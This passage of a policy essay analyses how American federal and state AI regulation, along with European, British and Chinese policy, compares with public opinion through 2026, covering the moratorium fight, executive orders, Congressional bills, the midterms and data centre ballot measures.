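While the states were writing their laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for internet infrastructure. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

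The defeat of the moratorium matched public opinion. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against the moratorium, found about three opponents for every supporter. The institute's wording may have increased the opposition, but few people who want more regulation would have had a reason to support the moratorium.

The vote, however, understates how many senators still wanted some form of the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, had negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children and on musicians' voices. When she withdrew from the deal, supporters no longer had enough votes to keep the moratorium, and Cruz voted to remove it.

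*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were seeking support for new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. They considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, but it didn't have enough support there either.

In the Annenberg survey, far more people wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI policy than wanted the states to. People can hold this view and still oppose the moratorium, because it would have removed state rules without putting national ones in their place. A strict national law that overrode the states might be much more popular.

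### Two executive orders

President Trump acted without Congress on 11 December 2025, issuing an executive order on state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal internet funding. Trump argued that American companies could not win the race with China if they had to follow 50 sets of rules.

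An executive order can't cancel a state law without Congress or the courts, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. But the order could discourage legislators in smaller states, who might not want to risk a lawsuit or the loss of federal funding. Its policy was close to one that the Senate had just rejected and most people seemed to oppose.

After trying to remove other people's rules, the administration set up a weak system of its own with the order of June 2026. The order moved somewhat towards public opinion by asking for government testing of new models, but it kept the tests voluntary. Most people in Verasight's survey that month wanted to require independent review.

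### From a House draft to a blocking power

Two days after the June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft Great American AI Act. It would have preempted some state laws for three years, required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and fined them up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules, Roll Call reported. A 30-day breach could cost a developer $30 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation.

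An explanatory document from Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could still enforce the national standards. This matters for people who distrust the federal government, because a state attorney general could sue an AI company even if the president told federal agencies to be lenient with the industry.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection in return for the power it took from the states. Such broad opposition doesn't necessarily make the bill a fair compromise, but it is hard to describe the bill as simply what the industry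 asked for.

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It bases duties on the developer's size and adds independent audits to the usual safety frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audits bring it closer to majority opinion than California's law is. Its sponsors said they wanted a national standard to protect people from catastrophic risk and to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

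Talks in the Senate went further. By September, the Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Stan reported that they had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

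Cruz had spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, so his part in these talks is one of the clearest signs that politicians were moving towards public opinion. It may also show how much he would give up to get preemption. The talks produced no vote in the autumn, and Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

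### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Kansas elected its first Democratic senator since 1932.

Some people read this as an instruction to regulate AI. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Haven (2026) goes further in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* and claims that a majority of voters took a stand against the technology industry.

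Polls are better evidence of what the public wants from AI policy than the election result is. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, as Smith notes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the election to transform AI law but thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A voter who chose a Democrat because of inflation may well support safety tests too, but the vote isn't evidence of that.

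Investors still expected the result to matter. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the following days. The fall is only weak evidence against the theory that regulation protects incumbents. If investors believed that theory, the biggest companies' shares should have risen, but investors may have been thinking about taxes, competition law or limits on data centres instead of safety rules.

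### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counted 41 local measures, and voters chose bans or other restrictions in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centres outright.

Opinion across the country is less one-sided than the 40 victories suggest. Measures like these tend to appear where a project is already unpopular, and some of those in Illinois were only advisory. But an October poll by Bowling Green State University also found broad opposition, with 71% of Ohioans supporting a temporary ban on new data centres.

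Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' worries included electricity bills, local control and the speed of construction. These have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. People can't vote on a model, but they can vote on the data centres it needs, and those votes may affect frontier AI more than any safety law passed so far. Hashim relays a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

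State politicians responded quickly to this opposition. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the Texas governorship after calling for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new Democratic U.S. senator, wants to end a Texas tax exemption for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion, but he will have no vote on it in Washington because the exemption is state law.

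### What the new Congress can do

Passing a contested law usually takes more than a majority in both chambers. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the president can veto whatever passes (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need

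- 4 Republican senators to end debate
- 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a veto

The first target looks possible because Republicans were already negotiating a fairly strict bill. The second would require an open revolt against Trump. So the president's position probably matters more than a few Senate seats either way.

Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may replace his advisers, and because AI companies will soften their opposition. This could be right, but it relies heavily on guesses about Trump's mood. Democrats will also have to agree among themselves on how much of state law to override, and several of the states with the strictest laws are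 Democratic.

Democrats will also have powers that don't depend on the president's signature. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) explains that they will chair the congressional committees from January and can issue subpoenas. They could demand safety records from developers or make officials explain how they chose which models to test under the June order. They could also put AI rules into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto, much as Republicans put their moratorium into a budget bill in 2025.

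### Officials' reasons for holding back

Competition with China is the reason American officials give most often, and it is a serious argument against slow licensing. If an American developer were three months ahead and had to wait an extra month before every release, it would lose a third of its lead in products, though it could keep working on its next model during the wait. But the argument is weak against disclosure. The full duties in the state laws would add about 4% to the cost of one large training run, by the earlier estimate, and much less to a frontier company's total spending. Chinese companies also have to pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public, so China evidently doesn't think that every rule would make it fall behind.

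Officials also complain that state laws conflict. They are partly right, because state legislators introduce hundreds of AI bills a year on subjects from hiring to chatbots. On frontier safety the conflict is small, because California, New York and Illinois use the same computation threshold. New York's usual deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but a company that meets it satisfies both. If twenty states each required a different audit, the burden would be a good reason to pass one national law, but the 2025 moratorium didn't include one.

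The third reason is that nobody knows how large the risks are. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation should follow the evidence. That is a reasonable argument for starting with incident reports before requiring expensive precautions, but a poor reason to oppose outside testing, which is one of the main ways to find out how dangerous a model is. Uncertainty about the risks also can't explain why New York reduced its fines, since a company pays them only if it breaks the law.

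The officials' stated reasons support some of the decisions much better than others, and they least support the decisions that removed testing and enforcement. The officials may still have been sincere, since a governor can honestly worry about driving companies away and also find it convenient that the companies agree.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union went against public opinion in a different way, by passing a broad law and then delaying part of it. It has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. It also wanted to make European business more competitive.

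In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of Europeans thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. They might have accepted a delay to get the standards right, but the delay wasn't a response to public demand. It didn't affect the duties for developers of frontier models, which had already begun to apply. Europe's rules for these companies therefore remain closer to public opinion than American federal policy, which still imposes no binding duties on them.

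In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons, which is enough to pass almost any law, but it has still not passed this one. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

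Ministers wanted American investment and didn't want to quarrel with the Trump administration, which had objected to European technology rules. That may be a sensible policy for a middle-sized country, but it also means that American politics can prevent regulation in other countries, where Americans can't vote.

China shows why congruence should be separated from responsiveness. Chinese policy is fairly close to what Chinese respondents chose in the seven-country experiment. But respondents may have learned these preferences from the policy, or thought it wise to agree with it. They also cannot vote out officials who ignore them.

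The Chinese government's draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful. Under the final version that July, companies only had to take effective measures to improve the data's quality, and research they did not offer to the public was exempt. The government made these changes after a public consultation, but companies had far more reason to want them than ordinary citizens did.

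### Why policy lags behind opinion

Low salience is the simplest explanation. Politicians have little to fear from ignoring a majority that cares more about other issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of immigration and healthcare policy in the American states, cites earlier research by Lax and Phillips, which found that policy matches opinion more often on issues that people care about. The study adds that states are more likely to match policy to opinion when the majority is lopsided. The majority on AI is lopsided, with about eight Americans thinking the government has done too little for every one who thinks it has done too much.

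The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul weakened the RAISE Act when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. The share who did so tripled in 2026, and over the same months Congress went from trying to block state laws to discussing a power to block models. But the models also became more capable and did more alarming things during that time. Officials might have changed their minds because of the danger even if voters had not noticed it.

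The moratorium vote fits this pattern less well. The public got its way in July 2025 even though salience was low, partly because governors and state attorneys general in both parties fought to keep their own powers. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium. Public opinion may prevail without much attention from voters when powerful people want the same outcome.

American institutions make it easier to block a policy than to enact one. In the data that Branham and colleagues used, many policies failed even though majorities of both the affluent and the middle class supported them. So the lack of a federal safety law by December 2026, about three and a half years after Congress began to debate one seriously, isn't surprising in itself. The same obstacles protected the public from the moratorium. But they can't explain what happened in California and New York, where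 the bills had already passed both chambers, or in Britain, where the government had enough votes to pass a law.

Industry influence explains the content of the laws better than it explains their timing. California dropped liability and audits, and New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and most of the fines. Large developers had opposed these provisions, or at least had the most to lose from them, while polls gave no sign that the public wanted them removed. The remaining requirements were mostly for disclosure, which places little burden on the companies and reassures voters, as Peltzman's theory predicts.

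This still falls short of Carpenter's standard for proving capture. Newsom had experts' advice and Hochul had an argument for consistency, and either might have made the same choice without any lobbying. The companies also lost the fight over the moratorium, which was probably the most valuable thing they sought, and Haven may be too quick to attribute Congress's inaction to the industry's money and access. Industry influence seems to work best on details that voters don't follow, and it worked badly when the question was simple enough for everyone to understand.

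The 2027 session should help to separate these explanations. If the main problem was that voters gave AI low priority, the national bill should keep its outside testing requirement for as long as voters rank AI among their main concerns. If the main problem was institutions, a popular bill will pass both chambers and Trump will veto it. If lawmakers reduce the testing requirement to another duty to publish reports while public support for testing stays at 80% or more, industry influence will be much harder to dismiss as an explanation.
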